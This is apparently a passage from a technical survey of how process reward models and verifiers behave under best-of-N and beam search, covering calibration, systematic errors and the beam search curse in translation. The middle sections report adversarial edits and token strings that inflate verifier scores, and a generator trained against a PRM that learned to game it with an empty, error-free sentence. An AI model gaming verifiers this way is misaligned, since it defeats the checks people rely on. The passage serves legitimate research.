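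Kwa and colleagues also examined the score distributions of two reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores were approximately normal on 16,000 outputs from Llama 7B-chat but ambiguous on random sequences of tokens. Both models' scores were consistent with light-tailed errors, though a score distribution is only indirect evidence about errors. Both models also scored complete replies rather than individual steps. A PRM that returns a number between 0 and 1 can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, but Iyengar's rule still applies to it. If many candidates receive almost the maximum score, the accuracy of a wide search depends on how many of them are correct.

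#### Systematic errors

Kwa and colleagues assume in both theorems that errors are independent of quality, but they say this seems not to hold in practice. If a verifier always gives the same score to the same text, its errors depend on the text. If it consistently overrates one kind of wrong step, a wider search is more likely to include such a step.

The last row of the table is an extreme version of this. Accuracy peaks at 88% with 10 candidates, because a correct candidate is then almost certainly present and an overrated one probably isn't. Adding more candidates mostly makes an overrated one more likely to be present. With 120 candidates, accuracy falls below the 30% achieved without the verifier. An ordinary test of the verifier could easily miss the problem, since it affects only one candidate in 100.

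The same error rate has a larger effect when selection repeats. If the verifier overrates 1% of candidates, a set of 4 includes an overrated one 3.9% of the time (1 − 0.99⁴), and a set of 16 does so 15% of the time. In a ten-step search, the chance that at least one step includes an overrated candidate is 33% with 4 candidates per step and 80% with 16.

Best-of-4 is exposed to fewer such errors only if the verifier is harder to fool when it scores complete outputs. If 1% of complete outputs fool it, best-of-4 fails in this way 3.9% of the time, compared with 33% for the stepwise search that generates the same amount of text. But if 1% of steps contain the flaw and one flawed step is enough to give a complete output the top score, best-of-4 also fails 33% of the time, because its four outputs contain 40 steps. Selecting once helps if the verifier can detect the mistake after seeing the end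 of the solution, or if the rule for combining step scores prevents one high score from deciding the result.

Iyengar provides evidence that many real errors are systematic. About a third of the wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH, fooled at least six of eight language models that acted as judges. Independent mistakes would be unlikely to coincide this often. These judges assessed complete answers, so the figure doesn't measure how often PRMs share mistakes about partial solutions.

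The harm comes from choosing the candidate with the top score. Iyengar also analyzes a verifier that only accepts or rejects, combined with a random choice among the accepted candidates. If 30% of candidates are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones, then 79% of accepted candidates are correct. Accuracy rises towards 79% as the pool grows and never declines. Wrongly accepted candidates limit accuracy, but rare errors can't dominate the selection because an overrated candidate is no more likely to be chosen than any other accepted candidate.

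### Small errors in long outputs

Rohatgi and colleagues examine how errors in value estimates add up over many steps. Their examples use the sampler from the previous section, which picks each step in proportion to the generator's probability times the estimated value.

In the first example, a generator writes H letters, each of which is *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability. An output succeeds if it contains no *c*. With exact values, the sampler never writes *c* and writes *a* and *b* equally often. If the verifier overrates every prefix ending in *a* by 10% and is otherwise exact, the sampler writes *a* 52.4% of the time. We can measure the difference between the two samplers by the largest gap in the probability of any event, such as "more than half the letters are *a*". This gap is about 19 percentage points at 100 letters, 55 at 1,000 and 98 at 10,000. It grows in proportion to the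 size of the error and the square root of the length, until the two samplers produce almost entirely different outputs.

Every output in this example still succeeds, because the verifier correctly assigns zero to any prefix containing c. The error reduces variety but doesn't change accuracy. This matters to a user who wants a faithful sample of all successful outputs, but not to one who wants a single correct answer.

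In the second example, the verifier's errors do reduce the reward. Each step is 0 or 1, and the reward is the share of ones. The verifier's estimates are correct but arrive one step late, so the score of a prefix ignores its latest step. All candidates for the next step therefore receive the same score, and the sampler chooses ones half the time, as the generator does without a verifier. With up-to-date values, it would choose them 73% of the time. Every late estimate is within a factor of two of the true value, so the error might look tolerable in a test of the verifier. A beam search that keeps several prefixes could still use the late scores, because it can drop a prefix one step after a bad choice, whereas step-level best-of-n has already discarded the alternatives by then.

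Errors don't always grow this way. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that longer outputs don't amplify them if the estimates are consistent, meaning that each prefix's score equals the average score of its possible continuations, weighted by the generator's probabilities. The estimates are then exactly right for a slightly different goal, and the sampler follows that goal without drifting further at each step. Training a verifier separately on prefixes and final results doesn't ensure that its scores meet this condition. The inflated score for the letter a violates it, as do the late scores.

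Another of their examples concerns verifiers that look accurate on average. An output consists of 40 binary choices and can succeed only if the first 20 are all zeros. The generator meets this condition about once in a million attempts. A verifier's scores can reflect this requirement but contain no information about which choices should follow the zeros. Its average error on the generator's ordinary outputs is about one in a million, because those outputs almost never begin with 20 zeros. A search that follows its scores produces the 20 zeros every time and gets no guidance on the remaining choices. Rohatgi and colleagues show that no algorithm can make up for the missing information if it relies on this verifier alone.

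#### Beam search with exact values

Beam search can fail even when the verifier makes no errors. In the earlier example with 20 choices, it had to keep more than 512 prefixes to preserve a route to the best reward, although every value was exact. The required number of prefixes grows exponentially with the number of choices, and the same construction with 40 choices needs more than 524,288.

Beam search fails there because each prefix's value is the average reward the generator would get by continuing without search. If the score were the best reward reachable from each prefix, beam search would find the best output even if it kept only one prefix at each step. That score is much harder to learn, because sampled continuations show how often the generator succeeds but may never include the best possible ending.

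Rohatgi and colleagues note that on some other problems, beam search earns a higher reward than sampling in proportion to the values. Their example of beam search failing doesn't establish how often real problems have the same structure.

### A theorem that favours beam search

In September 2026, He and colleagues proved that beam search can need far less computation than selecting once. In their setting, only one output of L tokens is correct, and the search can sample from the generator but can't see its probabilities. The search samples N next tokens from each prefix in the beam and estimates each token's probability from how often it appears. It drops tokens whose estimated probability is below a threshold, then keeps the b prefixes with the highest estimated likelihood. A reward model scores only the finished outputs.

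Let 1/C be the probability of the least likely token in the correct output, given the tokens before it. If N is large enough, the search loses the correct output with probability at most

L exp( −N / 2CL² ) + (2C/b) exp( −κ²N / 48C ).

The first term covers the risk that the threshold removes a correct token, and the second covers the risk that pruning removes the correct prefix. The number κ measures how clearly the correct prefix stands out from the others.

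For example, suppose the correct output has 20 tokens, each with probability 1/2, and κ is 0.25. With 10,000 samples per step, or 200,000 tokens in total, even a search that keeps only one prefix loses the correct output less than 5% of the time. The generator writes the whole output about once in a million attempts, so best-of-N needs roughly 21 million tokens on average to find it once. For a 40-token output, the search needs about 1.7 million tokens and best-of-N needs about 44 trillion. In the theorem, the work for beam search grows as a power of the length, while the work for selecting once can grow exponentially. Exact values provide the same saving, but here it comes from the generator's own likelihoods.

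The saving depends on the strong assumption that, at every length t, the correct prefix is at least e^(κt) times as likely as any other prefix of that length. He and colleagues show that some such condition is necessary. Without it, in some cases a beam of one prefix loses the correct output at least 75% of the time, however many samples it takes.

The condition applies even to a prefix that departs from the correct output only at its last token, so the correct token must always be the generator's most likely next token, by a margin that grows with length. With κ = 0.25, it must be about 22,000 times as likely as any alternative at the 40th token. Such a generator would write the correct output on its first attempt at temperature zero, where it always takes the most likely token. Search is useful in this setting only because the algorithm has no access to temperature zero or to the probabilities.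 Developers usually want search for problems on which the generator's most likely token is often wrong, and the theorem doesn't cover those. He and colleagues name the reliance on likelihood as the method's limitation, since the search may prune the best output before the reward model scores it if the generator gives that output a low probability.

Without the threshold, the search ranks prefixes by noisy estimates, and a rare token that happens to appear more often than its probability predicts can displace the correct one. Selection again favours overestimates, although no learned verifier is involved. In a problem that He and colleagues construct, each correct token has a probability of 2%, and ordinary beam search with up to 156 samples per prefix loses the correct output at least half the time. The threshold reduces the number of samples needed from roughly C² to roughly C. However,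 the ideal threshold depends on the probabilities of the correct tokens, which are unknown in practice.

The final choice among finished outputs can add another loss. The theorem bounds this loss by a term that includes 2√(C̄ε²), where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the generator's outputs and 1/C̄ is the probability of the whole correct output. In the 20-token example, C̄ is about a million, so the term stays below 0.1 only if ε² is below about 2.4 billionths. More samples and wider beams do not reduce it. A loss of this size is unavoidable on some problems, as He and colleagues prove, so the part of the guarantee that involves a learned model still depends exponentially on length. They also analyze a version that avoids the term by returning the surviving output with the highest estimated likelihood, which uses no verifier.

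## Tests of the verifiers themselves

Whether a wider or deeper search helps depends on which candidates the verifier overrates. Researchers have measured these errors directly by comparing verifier scores with sampled outcomes, with human annotations, and with the verifier's scores for edited solutions. Most of these tests use math problems and open PRMs with about 7 billion parameters.

### Overestimated chances of success

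If a value estimate is calibrated, prefixes that score 0.8 lead to a right answer 80% of the time. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) tested calibration by sampling continuations from each prefix and comparing the share that succeeded with the PRM's score. The main verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, overestimated the chance of success with all six generators. The problem was worse on AIME, a US high-school contest with harder problems than MATH.

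The table shows the expected calibration error for four of the generators. To compute it, Park and colleagues group prefixes by score, take the gap between the average score and the success rate in each group, and average the gaps.

| Generator | MATH-500 | After correction | AIME | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
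| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

One cause is that the chance of success depends on which generator finishes the solution, and the PRM isn't given that information. Another is probably that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was trained to classify steps as correct or incorrect. By that standard, a correct first step deserves a high score even if the generator rarely solves the problem.

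To correct the scores, Park and colleagues replaced the PRM's output layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the success rate, and trained it on prefixes from 500 MATH problems. The true chance of success should exceed the predicted 10% quantile for about 90% of prefixes, so that quantile is a cautious estimate. The table uses the median. Simpler corrections that rescale every score by the same rule often worked for weak generators but typically failed on AIME, because they do not distinguish the prefixes the PRM has overrated from the rest.

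A low calibration error doesn't make a score informative. As *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) points out, a verifier that gives every candidate the average success rate has a calibration error of zero. The error of 0.004 for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME is close to this case. That model solves only 0.4% of the problems in one attempt, so giving every prefix a score near zero would produce about the same error.

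A search can also rank candidates perfectly with badly calibrated scores. For example, squaring every score changes the calibration but not the order. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that a reward model can order every pair of outputs correctly and still have an arbitrarily large squared error. Overestimates therefore cause a wrong selection only when they differ between the candidates being compared.

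Inflated scores do more direct harm when a system uses them to decide how many samples to draw. With Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500, the uncorrected PRM's scores were so high that Park and colleagues' system drew about one sample per question instead of 64. Accuracy was 22.8%, compared with 47.6% for best-of-64. With the corrected PRM, the system used 64% of the 64-sample budget and reached 46.2%.

### Labels made from sampled continuations

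Zhang and colleagues tested how the source of training labels affects a PRM. They trained PRMs on labels from sampled continuations, from a language model acting as judge, and from people. They evaluated each PRM by best-of-8 selection and on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people marked the first wrong step, if any, in each solution. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of how often the PRM locates the first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a flawless one.

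| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The verifiers rank in opposite orders on the two tests. They differ only slightly in best-of-8, where a simple majority vote among the eight answers did better than all three, at 66.2%. They differ much more on ProcessBench. On its hardest problems, from the olympiad-level set Omni-MATH, the verifier trained on sampled continuations located the error in only 12% of flawed solutions and reported an error in 46% of those that had none.

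The noise in these labels comes partly from the completer's mistakes and partly from the small number of continuations. If continuations from a prefix succeed half the time, the soft label from 8 of them has a standard deviation of 0.18. Zhang and colleagues reduced the noise by keeping only the solutions for which sampling and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This kept about 40% of the data, and a verifier trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. They used the same filter on a larger dataset to build Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which reached an F1 of 73.5 and a best-of-8 accuracy of 67.6%.

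A verifier can do well in best-of-8 by judging mainly the final answer. Four of the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B, gave the last step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. The lowest score largely determines a solution's overall score when the designer multiplies the step scores or takes their minimum. Stepwise search has to discard prefixes before a final answer exists, so a good best-of-8 result is weak evidence that a verifier can guide it.

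### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Training on final answers also rewards flawed reasoning that reaches a correct answer. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a correct answer and at least one wrong step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B identified the error in 54% of them, averaged over the benchmark's four problem sets, and its 72-billion-parameter version did so in 58%. The other open PRMs that Zhang and colleagues tested identified the error in 4% to 38%.

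In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check the reasoning behind right answers that search had selected. In one case, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was asked for the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It calculated the sum as 3.318 instead of 3.847, but its answer was still right because the whole-number part of both is 3. In another, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct described a calculation in seven titled steps, then stated the right answer without carrying out any of them.

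The study covered best-of-N, a vote weighted by verifier scores, MCTS and a form of beam search that divides its prefixes into separate subtrees. Accuracy generally rose with more samples even when annotators counted flawed solutions as failures, so the search brought real improvement. But accuracy based on final answers alone was higher at every sample size. Flawed solutions were more common on harder problems, and more common among the solutions counted toward coverage than among those chosen by best-of-N. Part of the apparent gap between coverage and accuracy therefore consists of right answers that the generator reached by bad reasoning.

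A solution that reaches the correct answer despite a wrong step is good enough for a user who needs only the answer. But when a verifier is trained on final answers, that wrong step gets a positive label, and the verifier may give a high score to a similar step in a problem where the mistake matters.

### Question difficulty, sample size and unfamiliar solutions

In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared best-of-32 with majority voting on MATH-500, using Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B as generators. They graded each question's difficulty by how often the generator solved it in 10 attempts. Best-of-32 did worse than voting on easy questions and better on hard ones. In MCTS, choosing the highest-scoring solution also did worse than a vote on the easier questions.

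We would expect this pattern if the verifier occasionally makes large errors. If the generator is right 90% of the time, about 29 of 32 samples are right and 3 are wrong. A vote is then almost certain to succeed, while best-of-32 fails if the verifier overrates just one of the 3 wrong ones. On a hard question, most samples are wrong and a vote usually fails, so even an unreliable verifier can help.

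Larger samples also produced more cases in which the selected answer changed from right to wrong, and the increase was greater for selection by verifier than for voting. These counts leave out answers that changed from wrong to right, so they don't show that accuracy fell overall. For most questions, fewer than 5 samples had reached the top-scoring wrong answer. Li and colleagues conclude that verifiers score rare answers inaccurately because the training data contained few like them. However, if most wrong answers to a question are rare, the top-scoring one will usually be rare under any scoring method.

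Their temperature experiment supports the explanation more directly. Raising the sampling temperature makes the generator's outputs more varied. Best-of-N accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose, while coverage and voting accuracy stayed stable up to a temperature of about 0.9. The samples still contained the right answers, so the loss came from the verifier selecting wrong ones.

In *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertain PRM scores are for solutions from unfamiliar generators. They scored the same prefix repeatedly while switching off random parts of the verifier's network (Monte Carlo dropout), then measured the variance of the scores. The scores should barely change if training has firmly settled how the network judges a prefix. The test paired Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with the generators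 LLemma-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Variance was significantly higher when the solutions came from a generator whose style differed from the verifier's training data.

In one beam search step, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct step. The variance was 0.032 for the wrong step and 0.001 for the correct one, or standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.03. The wrong step's lead of 0.09 is about half the standard deviation of its score. If the scores are normally distributed around these values, scoring both steps again would reverse their order about 31% of the time.

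Song and colleagues chose the pair as an illustration, and the test used only 50 questions from MATH-500. Variance also measures disagreement within the verifier, not error. If the verifier consistently overrates a wrong step, the step's scores would have low variance, so a search that discounts uncertain scores could still select it.

### Edits that raise a score

Two studies from 2026 edited solutions to see which changes move a PRM's score. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) used edits that leave the final answer unchanged. It added steps that restate or recheck earlier ones, reordered steps without breaking their logical dependencies, or inserted confident words such as "clearly". The test set had 4,687 solutions to 1,000 problems, and about half of the solutions contained planted errors. The table shows how often each edit raised a solution's score by more than 10% of its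 original value.

| PRM | Added steps | Reordered steps | Confident words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-PRM | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-8B | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Adding steps worked best on the Qwen and DeepSeek models, and reordering worked best on Math-Shepherd and Skywork. Confident words were the least effective edit on all four. Almost no edit worked on the RLHFlow model, but its scores correlated only weakly with correctness (0.10, against 0.38 to 0.43 for the others), so its stability is not a sign of quality.

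Padding can raise a solution's score when the designer averages the step scores. If a solution has k steps with average score r, and m added steps have average score a, the average changes by m(a − r)/(k + m). Three restatements that score 0.9 would lift a six-step solution from 0.6 to 0.7. With the product or the minimum, an extra step can't raise the solution's score unless it also raises the scores of later steps. The percentages therefore depend partly on the scoring rule. They also count small changes to low scores, such as a rise from 0.05 to 0.06, which would seldom change which solution is selected.

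For Math-Shepherd-7B, added steps lowered the score by 0.027 on average but raised it substantially in 22% of cases. A search that generates both padded and unpadded candidates keeps the padded ones whose scores went up, so it can exploit an edit even if that edit lowers scores on average.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found that rephrasing, lengthening or shortening the text lowered the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B by only 0.01 to 0.04 on average. Changing the numbers in the question but not in the solution lowered the Qwen model's score by 0.85 and the Skywork model's by 0.45. Deleting the question lowered the scores by only 0.07 and 0.20, which suggests that both models' scores depend mainly on whether the text is consistent with itself.

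Tiwari and colleagues also used the verifier's gradients to find strings of tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. A string of 100 tokens, optimised on 8 AIME solutions, raised the average score of 8 other flawed solutions from 0.31 to 0.92 with the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model. The gain was only 0.06 with the 7-billion-parameter version, and the score fell with the Qwen model. The strings were mostly connectives, such as "Therefore", and formatting tokens. A generator would be very unlikely to write such a string by chance, so the result is closer to a worst case than to what a search would find.

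In a third experiment, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator to maximise a PRM's score. With the Qwen PRM, the generator learned to write a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence received a perfect score because it contained no mistake. With the small Skywork PRM, the average score on held-out problems rose from 0.25 to 0.64, while accuracy on the training problems never exceeded 4%. Rephrasing the trained generator's solutions lowered their score to 0.47. Rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered their score by only 0.02, but this was measured with the 7-billion-parameter version, so model size may account for some of the difference. The generator appears to have learned wordings that the verifier overrates and that ordinary solutions seldom contain.

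Developers can use such failures as training data. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained one model to write errors that fool a PRM while the PRM learned to detect them. Selecting solutions with the resulting PRM gave accuracy 3.4 percentage points higher than selecting them with the strongest other PRM.

### Errors that average accuracy doesn't reveal

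A common measure of a verifier is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports an AUROC of 0.954 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on the steps in ProcessBench. Even an AUROC this high is weak evidence of how the verifier would perform in a search.

Two hypothetical verifiers that both have an AUROC of 0.954 can fail at very different rates when a search has to find the one correct step among 16 candidates. The first scores 4.6% of wrong steps above every correct step and otherwise ranks perfectly. It fails 51% of the time, because any of the 15 wrong steps might be overrated. The second scores 4.6% of correct steps below every wrong step and otherwise ranks perfectly, so it fails only 4.6% of the time.

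Calibration over all candidates can mislead in a similar way. Suppose 1,000 candidates score 0.9 and 900 of them are right, which is perfect calibration. If 900 of the 1,000 come from easy questions and 882 of those are right, then only 18 of the 100 from hard questions are right. A search that selects a candidate scoring 0.9 on a hard question would then be right 18% of the time.

A more relevant test measures errors only among the candidates the verifier selects. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) does this by calculating calibration error from the top-scoring candidate for each problem. The result depends on the number of candidates and the generator, so researchers would have to repeat the test for each search they run.

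*Whether or Where?* (2026) shows how much the harm from repeated selection can depend on the generator. It examines reward models that score complete outputs, including Eurus-RM-7B on short programming tasks. When Eurus-RM-7B selected among programs by Llama 3 8B, accuracy at 32 samples was 1 percentage point below its peak, but with programs by Claude 3 Haiku it was 18 points below. The highest-scoring wrong programs looked polished. The paper concludes that no single number of samples is safe for every task, because a small group of overrated outputs can dominate the top scores.

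## Experiments that widen the search

Years before language models were used to search over reasoning steps, machine translation researchers found that wider search can lower translation quality. After every token, beam search keeps the partial translations with the highest model probability, without using a separate verifier. But probability is only a rough guide to quality, so a more thorough search can find translations that are more probable but worse.

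Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested eight language pairs with different beam sizes, meaning the number of partial translations kept during the search. In almost every case, quality rose to a peak and then fell as the beam grew. The best size was 4 for Czech to English and about 30 for English to Romanian. Quality fell mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) named the problem the "beam search curse" and noted that many researchers had seen quality fall with beams larger than 5 or 10.

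Short translations score well because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a good translation has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each, its probability is about 0.0008. A model that gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping immediately scores an empty translation higher. A narrow beam usually drops the empty translation because several first words are more likely. A wide enough beam keeps it, and it ends up scoring higher than every complete sentence.

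In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) widened the search as far as possible by using an exact search, which always finds the translation with the highest probability. Since each added token lowers the probability, the search can safely abandon a partial translation once it scores below the best complete one so far. They tested it by translating 2,169 English sentences into German. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

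| Search | BLEU | Missed the top-scoring translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (keeps one) | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Beam search with a width of 10 produced usable translations only because it often failed to find the top-scoring translation. For sentences of more than 40 tokens, that translation was almost always empty.

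Most of the damage disappeared when Stahlberg and Byrne divided the log probability by the length of the translation. On about half of the test sentences, exact search then reached a BLEU of 36.4, compared with 27.2 without the correction. A beam of 10 reached 36.3 with the corrected score, so exact search no longer hurt quality but barely improved it. When Koehn and Knowles had earlier tried the same correction with beam search, the best beam size rose to between 30 and 50 for almost all language pairs, but quality still fell with larger beams.

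### Coverage of wider beam searches

Yu, Li and Wang found a similar limit in searches over reasoning steps. They ran beam search on GSM8K and MATH with two generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. Some searches ranked prefixes by value estimates from a verifier trained on final answers, and others used a PRM. They widened the search either by keeping more prefixes, which also produces more finished solutions, or by comparing more candidates while keeping the same number of prefixes.

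As the search kept more prefixes, it lost its advantage over independent sampling and eventually fell behind. On Level 5 problems, the hardest in MATH, PRM-guided search had 2.5 percentage points higher coverage than independent sampling when each produced one solution, but 37.8 points lower coverage when each produced 32. Yu, Li and Wang note that the PRM's training labels were noisy, so search with a better PRM might fall less far behind.

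The pattern also appears in a follow-up experiment by Yu, Li and Wang (2025), which used value estimates with Mistral 7B on GSM8K. Their paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, reports the following coverage.

| Finished solutions | Independent samples | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% |

Going from 1 solution to 16 added 38 points for independent sampling but only 10 for beam search. Each independent sample starts from scratch, while the solutions from a beam search often share their early steps. If the search has dropped every viable prefix, all 16 solutions are wrong. If the generator solves a problem in 10% of attempts, 32 independent samples will include a right answer 97% of the time. A beam search that loses every viable prefix in 40% of its runs can find a right answer in at most 60% of them, however many solutions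 it finishes.

Beam search generated 8 continuations of each prefix it kept, so a search that finished 16 solutions produced roughly as much text as 128 independent samples. Even with that much text, it covered fewer problems than 16 independent samples did.

Comparing more candidates without keeping more prefixes didn't help either. Yu and colleagues summarize the earlier results as showing that coverage stayed flat or fell. In their own tests of this setting, the search keeps 16 prefixes from between 32 and 256 candidates. It keeps half the candidates at 32 but one in 16 at 256, where selection pressure is much higher and the search relies more heavily on the verifier's ranking.

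#### How much of the loss comes from selection

Yu, Li and Wang traced 77% to 89% of the failures in value-guided search to selection. In the rest, the generator had not proposed a valid prefix.

These percentages probably exaggerate how many failures a better verifier could easily prevent. On MATH, the validity test gave each of the 64 candidates 16 continuations, or 1,024 attempts at a single step. If the generator solves a problem only once in 1,000 attempts, at least one candidate would count as valid 64% of the time. Dropping that candidate would then count as a verifier error, even though the prefix had very little chance of success. The falling coverage is stronger evidence of harm because it doesn't depend on this test.

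#### What coverage leaves out

Coverage measures accuracy as if a perfect judge chose among a method's solutions. Beam search produces only one solution here, so its 75.4% in the table is the accuracy a user would get. But a user without an exact checker would probably get less than 90.8% from the 16 independent samples, because a vote or a verifier would sometimes choose wrongly.

The beam search also needs a final choice among its 16 solutions, so its 85.8% is an upper limit too. We can't tell from coverage which method would return more right answers, but coverage does show that the search lost right answers before any final choice.

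The figures for MATH come from the 2025 paper. The title of the journal version, *On the Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Beam Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2026), limits the claim to beam search. The narrower claim fits the experiments better, since a method that can return to earlier branches doesn't lose them permanently.

### Two scores for the same search

Dalal and colleagues measured accuracy instead of coverage and changed only the score used in the search. Their generators were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The 5,975 questions came from MR-BEN, a benchmark that covers ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. The search kept k prefixes and sampled k continuations of each, so a beam of 4 compared up to 16 candidates at a time.

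One score was the generator's own perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under the generator, and the search selected for low values. Unlike the uncorrected translation score, perplexity doesn't automatically favour short outputs, because it is averaged over tokens. The other score came from the PRM trained for *Math-Shepherd*. The table shows accuracy for each beam size.

| Generator | Score | Beam of 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
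|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Perplexity | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Llama | Perplexity | 59.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| Mistral | Perplexity | 42.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen | PRM | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| Llama | PRM | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Mistral | PRM | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 51.2% |

With a beam of 1, the generator writes one candidate at each step, so there is no selection. Compared with this baseline, a beam of 4 guided by perplexity lowered Llama's score by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. The same search guided by the PRM raised Qwen's score by 3.4 points, Llama's by 6.2 and Mistral's by 8.9.

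Dalal and colleagues attribute the losses to noise in the perplexity score, but noise alone can't explain them. If a score is unrelated to correctness, choosing the top-scoring candidate is the same as choosing at random, and accuracy doesn't change. Accuracy fell below that of a single sample, so wrong steps must have tended to have lower perplexity than right ones. The generator might, for example, assign lower perplexity to a familiar but mistaken argument than to a correct one.

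The losses are also uncertain. The standard error of Llama's accuracy grew from 1.3 points with a beam of 1 to 3.4 with a beam of 4. If the two figures were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 3.6 points, which is large compared with the 5.4-point fall in accuracy. Under the same assumption, each of the three gains with the PRM is about twice its standard error. The true uncertainty may be smaller, since both beam sizes were tested on the same subjects.

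Most of the benefit from the PRM came with the first increase in beam size. Increasing it from 1 to 2 added between 2.1 and 8.5 points. Increasing it from 2 to 4 raised the number of candidates from 4 to 16 and added between 0.4 and 2.0 points.

The largest beam in the experiment was 4, because a single subject took about a week on one A100 processor at that size. The results therefore don't show where accuracy with the PRM would peak, or whether it would. Dalal and colleagues say the results are consistent with their formula for the useful width, but they didn't measure the two quantities it depends on, the quality gap and the error size, so any PRM that kept improving accuracy up to a beam of 4 would have fitted it.

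#### Narrow margins between candidates

Dalal and colleagues examined Mistral's answers to high-school biology questions to see how individual selections go wrong. With perplexity as the score, accuracy fell from 63.0% with a beam of 1 to 59.7% with a beam of 4. In one search, a candidate with the wrong answer, C, scored −3.0405 and one with the right answer, A, scored −3.0496. The search chose C by a margin of 0.009, or about 1% in perplexity. A beam of 4 can hold both candidates, so such a small margin decides the result only when the search must choose one.

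They also looked at 25 questions that the beam of 1 answered correctly and the beam of 4 answered wrongly. The wrong solutions consistently scored higher. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a search that selects for high scores will usually return higher-scoring solutions, right or wrong. Questions on which the wider beam corrected a mistake would probably show the same difference.

Dalal and colleagues suggest checking the margin between the two highest-scoring candidates before widening the search. In the biology test, this margin was less than 0.1 in 44.3% of 2,770 selections. They take frequent small margins as a sign that the score can't separate good candidates from bad ones. The check doesn't require known answers, but it can mislead in both directions. A margin can be small because both candidates are correct versions of the same step, and it can be large because the verifier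 consistently overrates one kind of mistake. Dalal and colleagues also suggest comparing beam widths of 1 and 2 on a small set of questions with known answers. This measures the effect of widening directly, although a gain at 2 doesn't guarantee one at larger widths.

### Verifiers trained on different labels

In a September 2026 experiment, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* used a wider search than Dalal and colleagues and compared several ways of training the verifier. The generator was Qwen3-1.7B. Every search kept 4 prefixes and compared 16, 32 or 48 candidates at each step. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 and Gaokao, a set of Chinese exam problems, for verifiers built on Qwen3-4B.

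| Training of the verifier | MATH-500: 16 | 32 | 48 | Gaokao: 16 | 32 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human step labels | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.4% | 52.6% | 53.3% | 52.7% |
| Final-answer marks | 73.1% | 75.2% | 74.9% | 61.7% | 64.8% | 63.0% |
| Both, with guessed step labels | 68.2% | 64.4% | 65.7% | 56.4% | 49.9% | 53.4% |
| Both, each prefix scored separately | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.6% | 62.9% | 63.2% | 61.1% |
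| Both, errors treated as permanent | 68.5% | 68.2% | 69.9% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 56.8% |
| Both, errors can be repaired | 76.0% | 78.6% | 79.8% | 63.5% | 65.8% | 67.9% |

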